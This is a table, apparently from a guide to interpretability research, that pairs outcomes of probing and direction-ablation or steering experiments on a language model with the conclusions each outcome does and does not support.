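| A text-only baseline matches the probe | Wording is enough to explain the score, so the score is not evidence about processing. |
| The probe beats word counts but not a probe on another model's activations | The label may be readable from the text, or the two models may process the items alike. |
| The probe beats both | Its activations contain information about the label that the baselines missed. |
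| Accuracy on the control task is close to accuracy on the real task | Memorisation by the probe could explain the score, so a simpler probe is worth trying. |
| Selectivity is high | Memorisation is not enough to explain the score, but a cue that follows the label still could be. |
| Inserting a cue changes the probe's output while the process label stays the same | The probe relies at least partly on that cue. |
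| The error rate stays low on a fixed set of retested rewrites | The cues in that set do not explain the score. |
| Removing the direction changes behaviour far more than removing matched random directions | The model is sensitive to that direction, which may or may not represent the type of processing. |
| Removing the direction changes little, and a refitted probe still works | The model does not depend on that one direction, but it may use the same information elsewhere. |
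| Behaviour changes little after removing every direction a linear probe can use | The behaviour does not need the linearly readable signal at that layer. |
| Pushing along the direction changes how often the model repeats old answers on distractors, in the predicted way, and random directions do not | The direction influences the type of processing on the items tested. |
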